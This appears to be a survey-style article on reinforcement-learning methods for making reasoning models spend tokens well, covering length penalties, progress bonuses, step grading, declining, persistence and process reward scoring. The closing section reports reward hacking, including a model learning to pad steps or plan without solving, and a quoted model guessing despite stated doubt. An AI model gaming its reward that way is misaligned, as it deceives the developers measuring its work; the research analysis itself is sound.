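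As attempts got longer, the model's most common answer to a problem was right more often, but its individual answers varied more. A developer who samples many answers and takes a vote may therefore want longer attempts than one who uses a single answer. Nohara and colleagues found that the best penalty strength varied between methods and models, so in practice a developer has to find it by trial and error.

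How a penalty is distributed within the attempt also matters. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the whole attempt cut the average length from 9,988 tokens to 5,146 but barely improved accuracy. Adding step rewards and spreading the penalty evenly over the steps gave 46.3% accuracy with 5,499 tokens. An adaptive penalty, which varied between steps, gave 46.5% with 4,367 tokens. This reduction in tokens is more convincing than the 0.2-point gain in accuracy. A fixed penalty per step produced the shortest attempts but substantially reduced accuracy, especially on hard problems.

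*Length Value Model* (2026) trains a model to predict the penalty for the tokens still to come, so each new token can provide an immediate signal about whether continuing looks worthwhile.

### A reward for progress

In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to make each part of the reasoning more productive. They first examined a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's attempts. On problems where the model reasoned at great length, more reasoning often failed to improve its answer and sometimes made it worse. Stopping the reasoning earlier and taking a vote among several answers worked better.

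Meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT) divides the reasoning into episodes. In the main experiments, an episode is a stretch uninterrupted by words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". At the end of an episode, MRT tells the model that its time is up and asks for its best answer, a technique called truncation probing. Repeating this several times gives an estimate of the model's chance of being right at that point.

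Ideally, the model should become likely to answer correctly as early as possible. Cumulative regret measures how far it falls short:

cumulative regret = sum over episodes of (best achievable chance − model's chance)

The best achievable chance of a correct answer isn't known during training, so MRT instead gives each episode a bonus based on the model's chance of answering correctly if forced to answer immediately. The bonus is that chance after the episode minus the chance before it. MRT adds a weighted version of this bonus to the outcome reward.

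Suppose the model has a 0.05 chance of being right before it reasons, and chances of 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.70 after four successive episodes:

| Episode | Chance afterwards | Its own bonus | Its own and all later bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | +0.05 | +0.65 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | +0.60 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.60 |
| 4 | 0.70 | +0.65 | +0.65 |

In the third episode, the model might have ruled out the case it had been favouring. It has nothing to replace that case yet, so an answer forced at that point is less likely to be right. The episode gets a penalty even if ruling out the case made the fourth episode possible.

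Counting later bonuses as well would fix this, as the last column shows. But MRT's general formula rewards each episode only for its own progress. The third episode can still get credit from the outcome reward if the final answer is right. Estimating the chance from completions might also help, because the model could use what it had just ruled out.

### Why progress bonuses cancel out

As with the ideal credit for each token, the intermediate chances cancel when the bonuses are added up:

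(0.10 − 0.05) + (0.10 − 0.10) + (0.05 − 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65

This is called telescoping. An attempt that reached 0.70 in the first episode and then made no progress for three episodes would also get a total bonus of 0.65. Measured against a perfect score of 1, its cumulative regret would be 1.20, compared with 3.05 for the attempt in the table. The total bonus is therefore the same whether progress comes early or late, while regret is lower when it comes early.

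The reinforcement-learning version of MRT avoids part of this problem by comparing stopping with continuing. It cuts an attempt off after a random number of episodes. From that point, half of the new samples answer immediately and half continue reasoning, and the algorithm scores them as one group. If one of four immediate answers and three of four continued attempts are correct, the average score is −0.5 for stopping and +0.5 for continuing, so training favours continuing. If both succeed equally often, training favours neither, even though stopping would use fewer tokens.

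The theory behind such bonuses is much older. In reinforcement learning, "shaping" means adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards its goal. One early program, learning to ride a simulated bicycle, got a reward for moving towards its destination but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The developer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards a move from s to s′ with:

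shaping reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount the learner applies to later rewards, and γ = 1 means no discount. These rewards don't change which behaviour is best, whatever potential the developer chooses. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of reward for moving between situations can guarantee this for every task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual moves around a loop can still earn positive rewards, but going round the loop cannot increase the total.

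A progress bonus has this form if there is no discount and the potential is the chance that the model would answer correctly if forced to answer at that point. The standard theorem also sets the potential to zero once the attempt ends, so every attempt from the same starting point gets the same total bonus. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) illustrates this with a navigation task in which reaching the goal and dying in lava earn the same discounted shaping total, so only the task's own reward distinguishes them.

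The sum in the example leaves out that final reset, so it also rewards a high chance at the end. This adds to the outcome reward but doesn't make a shorter solution more valuable.

This guarantee limits what a progress reward can do about waste. If a 5,000-token solution and a 50,000-token solution are equally good under the outcome reward, they remain equally good after shaping. Shaping can still make learning faster or slower. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates. To make shorter solutions better, a developer has to change the objective, for instance by adding a penalty for length.

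Bonuses without this form change the objective, sometimes in the wrong direction. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts or delay the end of a task.

For language models, the guarantee is only approximate. *TACO* (2026) uses the same kind of potential to reward tool use, but notes that GRPO's rescaling departs from the theorem and that a forced answer gives only a rough estimate of a position's value. The theorem also describes the best possible behaviour, which training usually falls well short of.

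### What MRT achieved

Qu and colleagues applied the reinforcement-learning version to two models with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained DeepScaleR on 919 old AIME problems and R1-Distill-Qwen on 4,000 problems from a larger collection. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 54.5% | 44.9% |
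| Outcome reward | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Outcome reward and length penalty | 50.8% | not tested |
| MRT | 55.9% | 47.1% |

The gain from MRT was two to three times that from the outcome reward, but the difference was only about one percentage point. The length penalty reduced average accuracy by 3.7 points. That comparison covers one model and one kind of penalty, so it doesn't show that progress rewards always do better.

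MRT was roughly 1.5 times as token-efficient as training with an outcome reward, with measured gains of between 1.2 and 1.6 times. These figures compare the total tokens needed to reach a given accuracy by majority vote over several attempts, not the length of each attempt. During training, attempts stayed at around 5,000 tokens with either method and were only slightly shorter with MRT. The theory would suggest this, since the bonus rewards useful progress but doesn't directly penalize token use.

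In a separate test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to find errors in its solutions, go back and revise them. MRT reduced the tokens it needed by a factor of 1.6 compared with an outcome reward. But the forced answers require extra sampling during training, and Qu and colleagues did not compare the methods with equal total computation.

### Grading steps only after a right answer

Another approach checks the answer first and then grades how the model reached it. In Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, a wrong answer earns zero in this stage, so a model cannot gain by being brief and wrong. For a right answer, GPT-4.1-mini divides the reasoning into steps and labels each one:

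| Label | Meaning | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Advances the solution, for example by choosing a strategy | none |
| Mechanical | Carries out a routine calculation | 0.05 |
| Redundant | Repeats something already established | 0.20 |
| Reversion | Unnecessarily doubts or abandons a correct step | 0.25 |
| Error | Contains invalid reasoning | 0.40 |

The reward multiplies three numbers:

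reward = share of useful steps × penalty factor × 1 / (1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1))

N is the number of steps. The penalty factor is the product of four terms, one for each unwanted label, and each term is 1 minus the product of the label's weight and its share of the steps. For example, a correct answer might have 20 steps: 12 useful, four mechanical, two redundant, one reversion and one error. The three numbers are then 0.60, 0.94 and 0.40, so the reward is about 0.22. Without the redundant steps and the reversion, it would be about 0.28. Most of the increase comes from the higher share of useful steps, so even a mechanical step, with a weight of only 0.05, can noticeably lower the reward by reducing that share.

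Unlike a forced answer, these labels could give credit for ruling out a case even before doing so improves the model's best guess. But it often becomes clear only afterwards whether a doubt was unnecessary, so penalizing reversions could also discourage sensible checks.

Rewarding only correct final answers gives the model no training signal on problems it never solves. SCOPE-RL therefore has an earlier stage that breaks hard problems into sub-questions with checkable answers. The model sees the sub-questions but not their answers. Half of the reward depends on how many sub-questions it answers correctly before its first mistake, and the other half requires every sub-answer and the final answer to be correct. Three correct answers followed by a wrong fourth would earn 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375, where a reward based only on the final answer might give nothing.

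The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on 2,400 problems from each of two collections and measured average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Training | DAPO-Math: accuracy | DAPO-Math: tokens | Big-Math: accuracy | Big-Math: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 55.80% | 6,936 | 53.58% | 8,228 |
| Sub-questions only | 65.86% | 6,948 | 62.36% | 6,245 |
| Sub-questions, then step grades | 66.35% | 5,815 | 64.79% | 5,994 |

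Compared with the outcome reward, the full method used 16.2% fewer tokens on one collection and 27.1% fewer on the other. Most of the accuracy gain came from the sub-questions. The step grades accounted for all of the token saving with DAPO-Math, but cut only a further 4% with Big-Math. The original model had used 5,727 tokens, so much of the saving came from avoiding the extra length that outcome training had added.

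The design of the step reward also matters a lot. Starting from the same model after the sub-question stage, a version whose reward left out the share of useful steps reached only 58.81%, and one with a simple penalty for overlong answers reached 59.81%. Both did worse than the model without the second stage. A version that graded the whole attempt at once reached 63.98% and used 7,277 tokens, so grading steps separately seems to have helped.

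To validate the labels, Liu and colleagues compared a judge model with two experts on about 1,250 steps. The judge matched the experts' consensus on whether a step was useful 88% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 90% of the time. That is a good result, but the judge was the Gemini model that evaluated the finished system, not GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the training rewards. The comparison also didn't test whether the judge could tell the four unwanted labels apart.

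### Letting the user set part of the price

All these methods leave the developer to decide how much effort a right answer is worth. Users often know this better, since one person might ask a question out of idle curiosity and another might ask it to help make an important decision. Developers increasingly let users choose the level of effort. According to *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), each of the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has roughly five or six effort settings.

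A developer can train a model to follow an effort setting by including the setting in the prompt and adjusting the length penalty to match. DeepSeek (2026) did this for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The prompt contains an effort value from 1 to 100, and the penalty per token falls exponentially as the value rises. The "low" and "high" settings that customers see correspond to values of 50 and 75. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method with a linear length penalty.

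In the earlier example, a low setting might correspond to a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens and a high setting to 0.005. On the high setting, the long attempt is worth 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 and the guess 0.015, so the model should work through the problem. On the low setting, it should guess. That is a reasonable response to the user's choice, though the user might prefer the model to admit that it hasn't solved the problem.

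The developer still has to choose how heavily to penalize length at each effort setting. In *e1* (2025), the effort setting had no control over response length under a small penalty, but it did under one ten times larger. The paper's own method uses statistics from the model's current attempts, so the developer doesn't have to choose a fixed penalty. After the model was trained on mathematics, the effort setting also changed the length of its responses in other subjects.

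Users have to choose a setting, usually without knowing how hard a question will be for the model. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) points out that they also don't see how much reasoning they receive or whether it helped.

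## Teaching a model to continue, change approach or stop

A length penalty discourages long reasoning, but it doesn't teach a model when to continue with a struggling approach, change to another or stop. These decisions need separate training targets, because correcting one kind of error tends to produce the opposite kind. A model that learns to stop hopeless attempts sooner will also abandon some that would have succeeded, and one that learns to stay with promising approaches will also stay with some bad ones.

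### Declining instead of guessing

*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies stopping with Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver uses basic arithmetic to combine a set of numbers into a target. One example is to make 151 from 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44. The puzzle needs no outside knowledge, and it gets harder as the set grows from three numbers to eight.

Five models made many more errors on the harder puzzles but almost never declined to answer. Without prompting, only DeepSeek-V3.2 declined any, in under 1% of cases. When the researchers told the models to admit that a puzzle was beyond them, the models still went ahead with over 80% of their hopeless attempts on the hardest puzzles. The instruction also caused Qwen3-32B to decline about 10% of the hardest puzzles it usually solved, while it declined only about 30% of those it usually failed.

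The researchers call this work on problems beyond a model's ability futile reasoning, and they found three patterns:

| Pattern | What the model does | Share of futile attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Specious reasoning | Gives a plausible derivation that contains an error, such as using a number twice | 57–68% |
| Endless generation | Keeps proposing new combinations | 30–40% |
| Degenerate repetition | Repeats the same steps | 13% on the easiest puzzles, 2% on the hardest |

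The training method, CaRL, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that never declines never receives the 0, so this reward alone gives it little to learn from. CaRL therefore converts each failed attempt into an example of declining. It keeps the reasoning, removes the final answer, and has the model write that it cannot solve the problem and summarize how far it got. The original attempt and the converted one then go into the same GRPO group.

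CaRL gives groups with no right answers a training signal by adding converted copies. If it adds eight copies to a group of eight wrong attempts, each wrong answer scores −1 and each copy that declines scores +1.

The researchers trained two models on Countdown and tested them on both Countdown and Sudoku. The last column gives the share of failures in which the model answered wrongly instead of declining.

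| Model and puzzle | Accuracy, before and after | Wrong answers as a share of failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Countdown | 59.7% to 61.0% | 65.5% to 7.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, Countdown | 63.3% to 67.3% | 78.6% to 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Sudoku | 46.9% to 46.3% | 89.4% to 43.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, Sudoku | 50.8% to 44.9% | 80.5% to 36.0% |

On Countdown, this is a very good result. Wrong answers from the smaller model fell from about 26% of all its responses to under 3%, with no loss of accuracy. (The untrained models declined 13.9% and 7.9% of the time in this test, which fits poorly with the study's statement that such models never decline.)

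The larger model's six-point drop on Sudoku is more worrying, but it may come from training on a single kind of puzzle. Training the same model on Countdown with an ordinary outcome reward also lowered its score, by seven points.

The converted examples mattered most for the smaller model. Without them, under the same reward, 99% of its failures were still wrong answers, compared with 23% of the larger model's. Imitation alone generalized badly. Models trained only to copy a fixed set of right answers and refusals declined over 90% of Sudoku puzzles and solved none.

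CaRL mainly teaches a model to withhold a bad answer, which is slightly different from stopping early. Each converted example contains all the failed reasoning, and declining after 30,000 tokens gets the same reward as declining after 300. Responses still got shorter. The smaller model used 16% fewer tokens on the 2024 AIME and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, and it used 25% fewer on GPQA and lost 1.5 points.

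Declining also doesn't mean that a problem has no solution. The trained model declined the puzzle with target 151, but (65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) / (99 + 68) solves it.

### The threshold hidden in the reward

A reward for declining implies a chance of success below which the model should decline. If an answer has probability p of being right, CaRL's expected reward for giving it is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

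Declining earns 0, so the model should decline when p is below one half. The group scores have the same threshold, because a converted example gets a positive score only if wrong attempts outnumber right ones. For example, declining scores +0.41 with two right and six wrong attempts, and −0.50 with six right and two wrong. When measuring behaviour, Guan, Zeng and colleagues also count a puzzle as solvable if the model gets it right more than half the time.

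The threshold for answering depends on the rewards. If a right answer earns 1, declining earns d and a wrong answer earns −w, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the probability of being right is above (d + w) / (1 + w).

| Right answer | Declining | Wrong answer | Decline when the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0 | −0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
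| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

A developer who sets the penalty at −1 therefore assumes that a wrong answer is as harmful as a right answer is useful. That may be reasonable for a puzzle, but the developer would want a much larger penalty where a user might act on a wrong answer without checking it.

### One try or ten

Suppose a model solves a problem one time in ten. If it has one try and nobody can check the answer, the expected score for answering is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model should decline.

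Now suppose a program can check each answer, and the system makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The system can return an answer that passes the check, or decline if none does, so it never has to give a wrong answer. Its expected reward is 0.65 before any deduction for computation. A model that had learned to decline would produce ten refusals and receive zero reward.

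The right label therefore depends on how people will use the model. The attempt should get a "decline" label if the model gives a single unchecked answer, but a "continue" label if it is part of a search with a checker and a 10% chance of a solution is worth the tokens. A developer who wants both uses could state the setting in the prompt, or penalize only the whole system's final answer.

The correct label also changes as the model improves. If training raises the chance of success on this problem from 10% to 60%, "decline" becomes the wrong label. CaRL makes its examples from the model's current attempts, so they can reflect such changes, but only on problems the model still attempts. If the model starts declining this problem 90% of the time while it still succeeds on only 10% of its tries, the chance that a group of eight responses contains a right answer falls from 57% to under 8%. If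 the model declines all eight times, the group has no effect on training. A model that learns to decline too early may therefore miss the training that would have taught it to solve the problem.

### Predicting success before starting

Using any of these thresholds well requires an estimate of the chance of success. Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, trained models to predict it. Their method, MAPR, uses separate prompts to have the model solve each problem and predict how often it will succeed, how long a correct solution will be and which concepts the solution will use. The model makes 16 attempts and eight sets of predictions per problem, and MAPR grades the predictions against the attempts.

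A length prediction earns 1 if it falls between the shortest and longest right attempts. A predicted concept counts if it appears in more right attempts than wrong ones. The reward for predicting the success rate is:

reward = 0.01^|predicted rate − actual rate|

An exact prediction earns 1, an error of 15 percentage points earns about 0.5, and an error of 50 points earns 0.1. The three rewards are averaged with equal weight.

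Under ordinary GRPO training, the model kept predicting a success rate above 80%, well above its real rate. With MAPR, its predictions fell to about the right level within 80 updates. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was also higher with MAPR. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.5%, compared with 42.5% under GRPO, and a 14-billion-parameter model scored 60.6%, compared with 56.8%. Accuracy and prediction improved at about the same time, but this doesn't show that better self-assessment caused the better answers.

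Kim and colleagues then used the predictions to save computation during training. A faster version of MAPR skips a problem if its predicted success rate is consistently 0 or 1, and cuts off attempts that go too far past the predicted length. It reached the accuracy of ordinary training 1.28 times faster.

Skipping problems this way has two drawbacks. First, the formula rewards an extreme prediction more than the mean of the model's estimates. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to a success rate of 0 and probability 0.4 to a success rate of 1. Predicting 0 earns an average reward of about 0.60, while predicting the mean, 0.4, earns 0.12. The model therefore learns to predict 0, one of the values that lead to skipping. Second, the method doesn't reconsider skipped problems, because that would take extra computation. A problem that looked impossible early in training stays excluded even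 if the model later becomes able to solve it.

### Does falling effort show good judgement?

Models sometimes reduce their effort on hard problems without special training, and researchers disagree about why. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

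As the puzzles grew, the models at first used more thinking tokens. Near the size where accuracy fell to almost zero, they began to use fewer, although most were well below their token limits. The Apple researchers interpreted this as a basic limit on how reasoning scales with difficulty. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests instead that the models implicitly recognized that they could not finish.

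In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the models were often making a sensible decision about length. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well in under 5,000 tokens, though the test had few trials.

This reply explains only part of the result. Lawsen estimates that a 64,000-token limit leaves room to list the moves for at least 12 disks, but most models failed before reaching nine disks. They may have stopped because of a wrong estimate of the remaining room, which would still be a bad decision. Writing a well-known program also doesn't show that a model can carry out hundreds of moves correctly. Shojaee and colleagues found that performance didn't improve even when they gave models the algorithm.

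Lawsen's other objection is stronger. In one of the puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under certain rules. It has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three people. The test counted every response to these versions as a failure, so a model that correctly said the puzzle was impossible got no credit. A training reward with the same fault would teach models to invent solutions. CaRL's reward would be only slightly better unless the answer key included "impossible", because a model that proved the puzzle unsolvable would get the same 0 as one that gave up.

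Token use can fall because a model judges well when to stop or because it gives up too soon. To test which is happening, a developer could make the model continue from where it stopped and measure how often it succeeds.

### Dropping a promising approach

A model can also work for a long time but change approach too often, a fault known as underthinking. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this fault in QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, using another language model to divide each attempt into "thoughts" wherever the approach really changed. On the 2024 AIME, wrong attempts used 225% more tokens than right ones and changed approach 418% more often.

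Hard problems could cause both the switching and the wrong answers, so the researchers also checked whether the abandoned thoughts were correct. They showed each thought and the correct answer to two judge models, and counted the thought as correct if either judge was fully confident that it could lead to the answer. Over 70% of wrong attempts contained at least one correct thought.

They turned this into an underthinking score, which is averaged over wrong attempts:

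underthinking = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct thought / all tokens)

An attempt with no correct thought scores 0. In one attempt of 7,681 tokens, the first correct thought ended after 411 tokens, so the score was 0.946, the share of tokens that came after it. DeepSeek-R1's average score was 0.370 on the AIME problems and 0.654 on the hardest MATH problems.

The 70% figure may be too high. In a check on 90 final thoughts, the judges wrongly accepted 18% of those that led to wrong answers. If an attempt contained ten worthless thoughts and the judges made independent errors at that rate, they would accept at least one of them 87% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, but an attempt with many thoughts still gives the judges many chances to mistake it for underthinking. The judges were also different models from those that abandoned the thoughts, so they might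 have been able to finish a solution that the original model could not.

To discourage a model from changing approach too soon, Wang, Liu and colleagues made words such as "alternatively" less likely for a few hundred tokens after each new thought began. This improved accuracy without further training, but it discourages useful changes of approach as much as harmful ones.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, tried to discourage only the harmful ones. Their method has four steps:

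1. Find places where the model may have changed approach, using either set phrases or a jump in the model's uncertainty about its next words.
2. Give the model the question and one abandoned thought, and have it continue while suppressing words such as "wait" and "but".
3. Keep the thought as promising only if this continuation reaches the right answer.
4. Train the model to prefer the successful continuation to what it originally wrote after that thought.

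The researchers tested the method on four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average token use fell by 19% to 35%, and average accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 points. All the training problems were mathematical, but accuracy on programming problems also rose, by 2.9 to 11.4 points. Methods rarely reduce token use and improve accuracy so consistently, and this is good evidence that these models did switch too much.

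The label for a promising thought is still rough because it depends on one continuation. It also doesn't show that the thought helped, since on an easy problem the continuation will usually succeed even after a harmless opening remark. Comparing success with and without the thought would fix this. The method also discards thoughts whose continuations fail, so the training data never includes an example where switching was the better choice.

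### Switching more on harder problems

Whether a model switches too much also depends on the problem. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, introduced HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved mathematical problems. They graded its problems from Level 0, which people have already solved, to Level 3, where a solution would be a major breakthrough. They then counted words that signal a change of strategy in the reasoning of three models:

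| Switches per 1,000 tokens | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.81 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.69 | 3.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.86 | 3.41 |

The rate rose with every level in all three models. On failed attempts, some models also used fewer tokens as the problems got harder. DeepSeek V4 Pro's token use fell from 79,100 at Level 0 to 54,800 at Level 3, while Kimi K2.6's rose slightly. The researchers' simplest explanation is that models give up on each line of reasoning sooner when a problem is hard.

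Switching approaches often may be a mistake, but it may also be sensible. Most approaches to an unsolved math problem will fail, so a solver should expect to drop many of them. A fixed penalty on switching would penalize the model most on these problems, even without evidence that the approaches it dropped were promising.

In one failed attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something" and then submitted a guess. The task asked for a solution and gave no credit for declining. A model may express accurate doubts about its answer and still guess because the scoring gives it no reason to decline.

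### Finding another approach

A model that should change approach also needs a different approach to try. *The Model Knows Another Way* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) argues that when every attempt in a group fails, the model may have chosen the same unsuitable strategy each time, even if the problem seems too hard for it.

Researchers grouped a model's attempts by its internal activity and found five general strategies that the model could reliably be made to use with a short written instruction. For any one problem, the model mostly used a single strategy. When all the initial attempts at a problem had failed, switching to the best alternative strategy solved more of these problems than making extra attempts in the usual way. The researchers chose that alternative in hindsight, so the result shows how much switching could help if the model knew which strategy to pick.

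The training method, PSRA, has to try several strategies to find a useful one. The model first attempts each problem twice with each of the five instructions and twice with no instruction. PSRA then allocates an average of ten more attempts per problem to the prompts most likely to produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. Suppose the initial estimate of a strategy's success rate is 25%, and both trial attempts fail. PSRA's formula then gives a 50% chance that at least one of five more attempts will be right. With an initial estimate of 10%, the chance would be only 23%, so the extra attempts would probably go to other prompts.

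When an instruction leads to a right answer, PSRA also trains the model to produce that solution without the instruction. On problems where the original model had failed all 16 attempts, the model solved 26% after PSRA training, compared with 17% after ordinary GRPO with the same number of training attempts. For 73% of the recovered problems, the model's first correct solution used a strategy other than its usual one. These results cover only Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, but they show that failing every attempt in a group is weak evidence that a model should stop.

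### Continuing after a failed search

In some tasks, models fail mainly because they stop too soon. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about small details in large images by zooming in on different regions. Giving up or answering too early accounted for 75.1% of failures in Qwen3-VL-8B and 85.4% in Gemma4-E4B.

When a model gives a wrong answer during training, the method removes the answer and the reasoning just before it, but keeps the record of the regions that the model has already examined. It then adds a sentence about needing to look elsewhere and forces the model to zoom in again. This repeats until the model answers correctly or reaches a limit. The method recovered between 18% and 29% of failed attempts and made groups with no right answers about 40% less common.

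CaRL turns a wrong answer into an example of declining, while the method of Sarch and colleagues turns it into an example of searching further. At a recovery rate of 18–29%, CaRL's reward would favour declining. But a program can check every answer during training, so continuing only uses more computation, and the recovered attempts provide successes that the model would not otherwise have had.

On the hardest images, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 66.0% accuracy, compared with 50.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Forcing the ordinarily trained model to keep searching raised its score only to 52.8%, so more turns alone don't explain the gain. A method that restarted from scratch on unsolved problems reached 59.4%. This suggests that the record of failed searches was useful, which makes sense when the model has to find something in a place it hasn't yet looked.

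In ordinary use the model has no answer key, so it has to decide when to continue. Sarch and colleagues also trained the model to label each of its answers "accept" or "retry", and it searches again if it gives "retry" a probability above one half. Without this training, accuracy across all the images was 66.6% instead of 70.3%.

The cut-off of one half is convenient, but an accept-or-retry label describes only the current answer. The developer would also have to estimate how much another search would improve that answer, as with other stopping decisions.

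## Checking that step scores improve reasoning and are not gamed

Many of the signals described so far score part of an attempt, and a model in training will learn whatever raises the score. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) recount three objections to process reward models from the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), which are that steps are hard to define, that their correctness is hard to judge, and that models learn to exploit a learned scorer. Such exploitation is called reward hacking, or raising the measured reward without doing what the developer wanted.

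Judging steps has become much easier, because reasoning models now find mistakes far better than reward models trained on human labels did. But defining a step is still mostly a matter of convention. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) divided attempts into steps by sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, and scored the steps using judge models, rules that matched intermediate values or the model's own uncertainty. None of these designs helped at any of the three model sizes or on either of the two datasets. The scores that did look plausible each suited only one kind of task, such as linear algebra or logical inference.

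Reward hacking is the objection to step scores that has held up best. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* still cites it, along with the resources needed to retrain the scorer and the extra complexity. DeepSeek used learned scores to reward general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in its second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

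### How the scoring rule creates incentives

Even accurate step scores can encourage bad behaviour if the developer combines them in the wrong way. Suppose each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are. One attempt has ten steps at 0.90 and another has four at 0.95:

| Attempt | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
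| Four steps at 0.95 | 3.8 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The shorter attempt is much more likely to be entirely correct, but adding the step scores ranks the longer one higher. A model trained on the sum can gain almost a full point by restating the question, since a restatement is nearly always correct. It gains nothing from the restatement if the scores are multiplied instead.

This kind of padding can't raise a sum of step scores if none of them is above zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version that scores each step by the logarithm of its probability of being correct. The totals are then −1.05 for the ten-step attempt and −0.21 for the four-step one, the same ranking as the product gives. But this version can favor leaving steps out, because an attempt with no steps gets zero, the highest possible score.

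A model can also raise its score by moving the boundaries between steps. If it splits a step scored 0.81 into two scored 0.90, the product of the scores doesn't change, but the sum rises from 0.81 to 1.80 and the lowest score rises from 0.81 to 0.90.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that when one error invalidates the whole attempt, the right goal is the product of each step's probability of being correct. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being correct, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all are correct is 37%. In a test on 50 model attempts at grade-school problems, 16% were scored as having at least 80% of their steps correct but still ended in a wrong answer.

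But a weak model learns very slowly from the product. Raising the accuracy of each step from 95% to 96% increases the chance of 100 correct steps by only about one percentage point, while raising it from 98% to 99% increases that chance by about 23 points. Emadi therefore suggests starting with the sum and shifting weight to the product as the model improves.

### Scoring an attempt by its weakest step

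Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use the lowest score instead. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Under their rule, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and the steps after it get zero. An invented example shows the difference, with negative scores for bad steps:

| Step | Score | Credit when scores are added | Credit from the weakest step |
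|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a plan | +0.8 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Sets up an equation | +0.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Makes a mistake | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Continues from the mistake | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

When the step scores are added together, training encourages the plan and discourages the attempt to carry it out. The model can most easily increase its reward by planning without ever solving the problem, and Cheng and colleagues saw a model learn to do this. The weakest-step rule removes this incentive because an extra step can never raise the lowest score.

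In practice they use a smooth version, which multiplies each score by a weight:

weight of a step = exp(−score / 0.1) / sum of exp(−score / 0.1) over all steps

In the example, the mistake gets about 95% of the weight, so adding the weighted scores gives nearly the same credits as the last column.

The rule gives no credit for recovering from a mistake. Even if the model repairs the error, the lowest score is still −0.6. A developer who wants the model to correct itself would need a scorer that detects repairs, or enough weight on the final answer to reward them.

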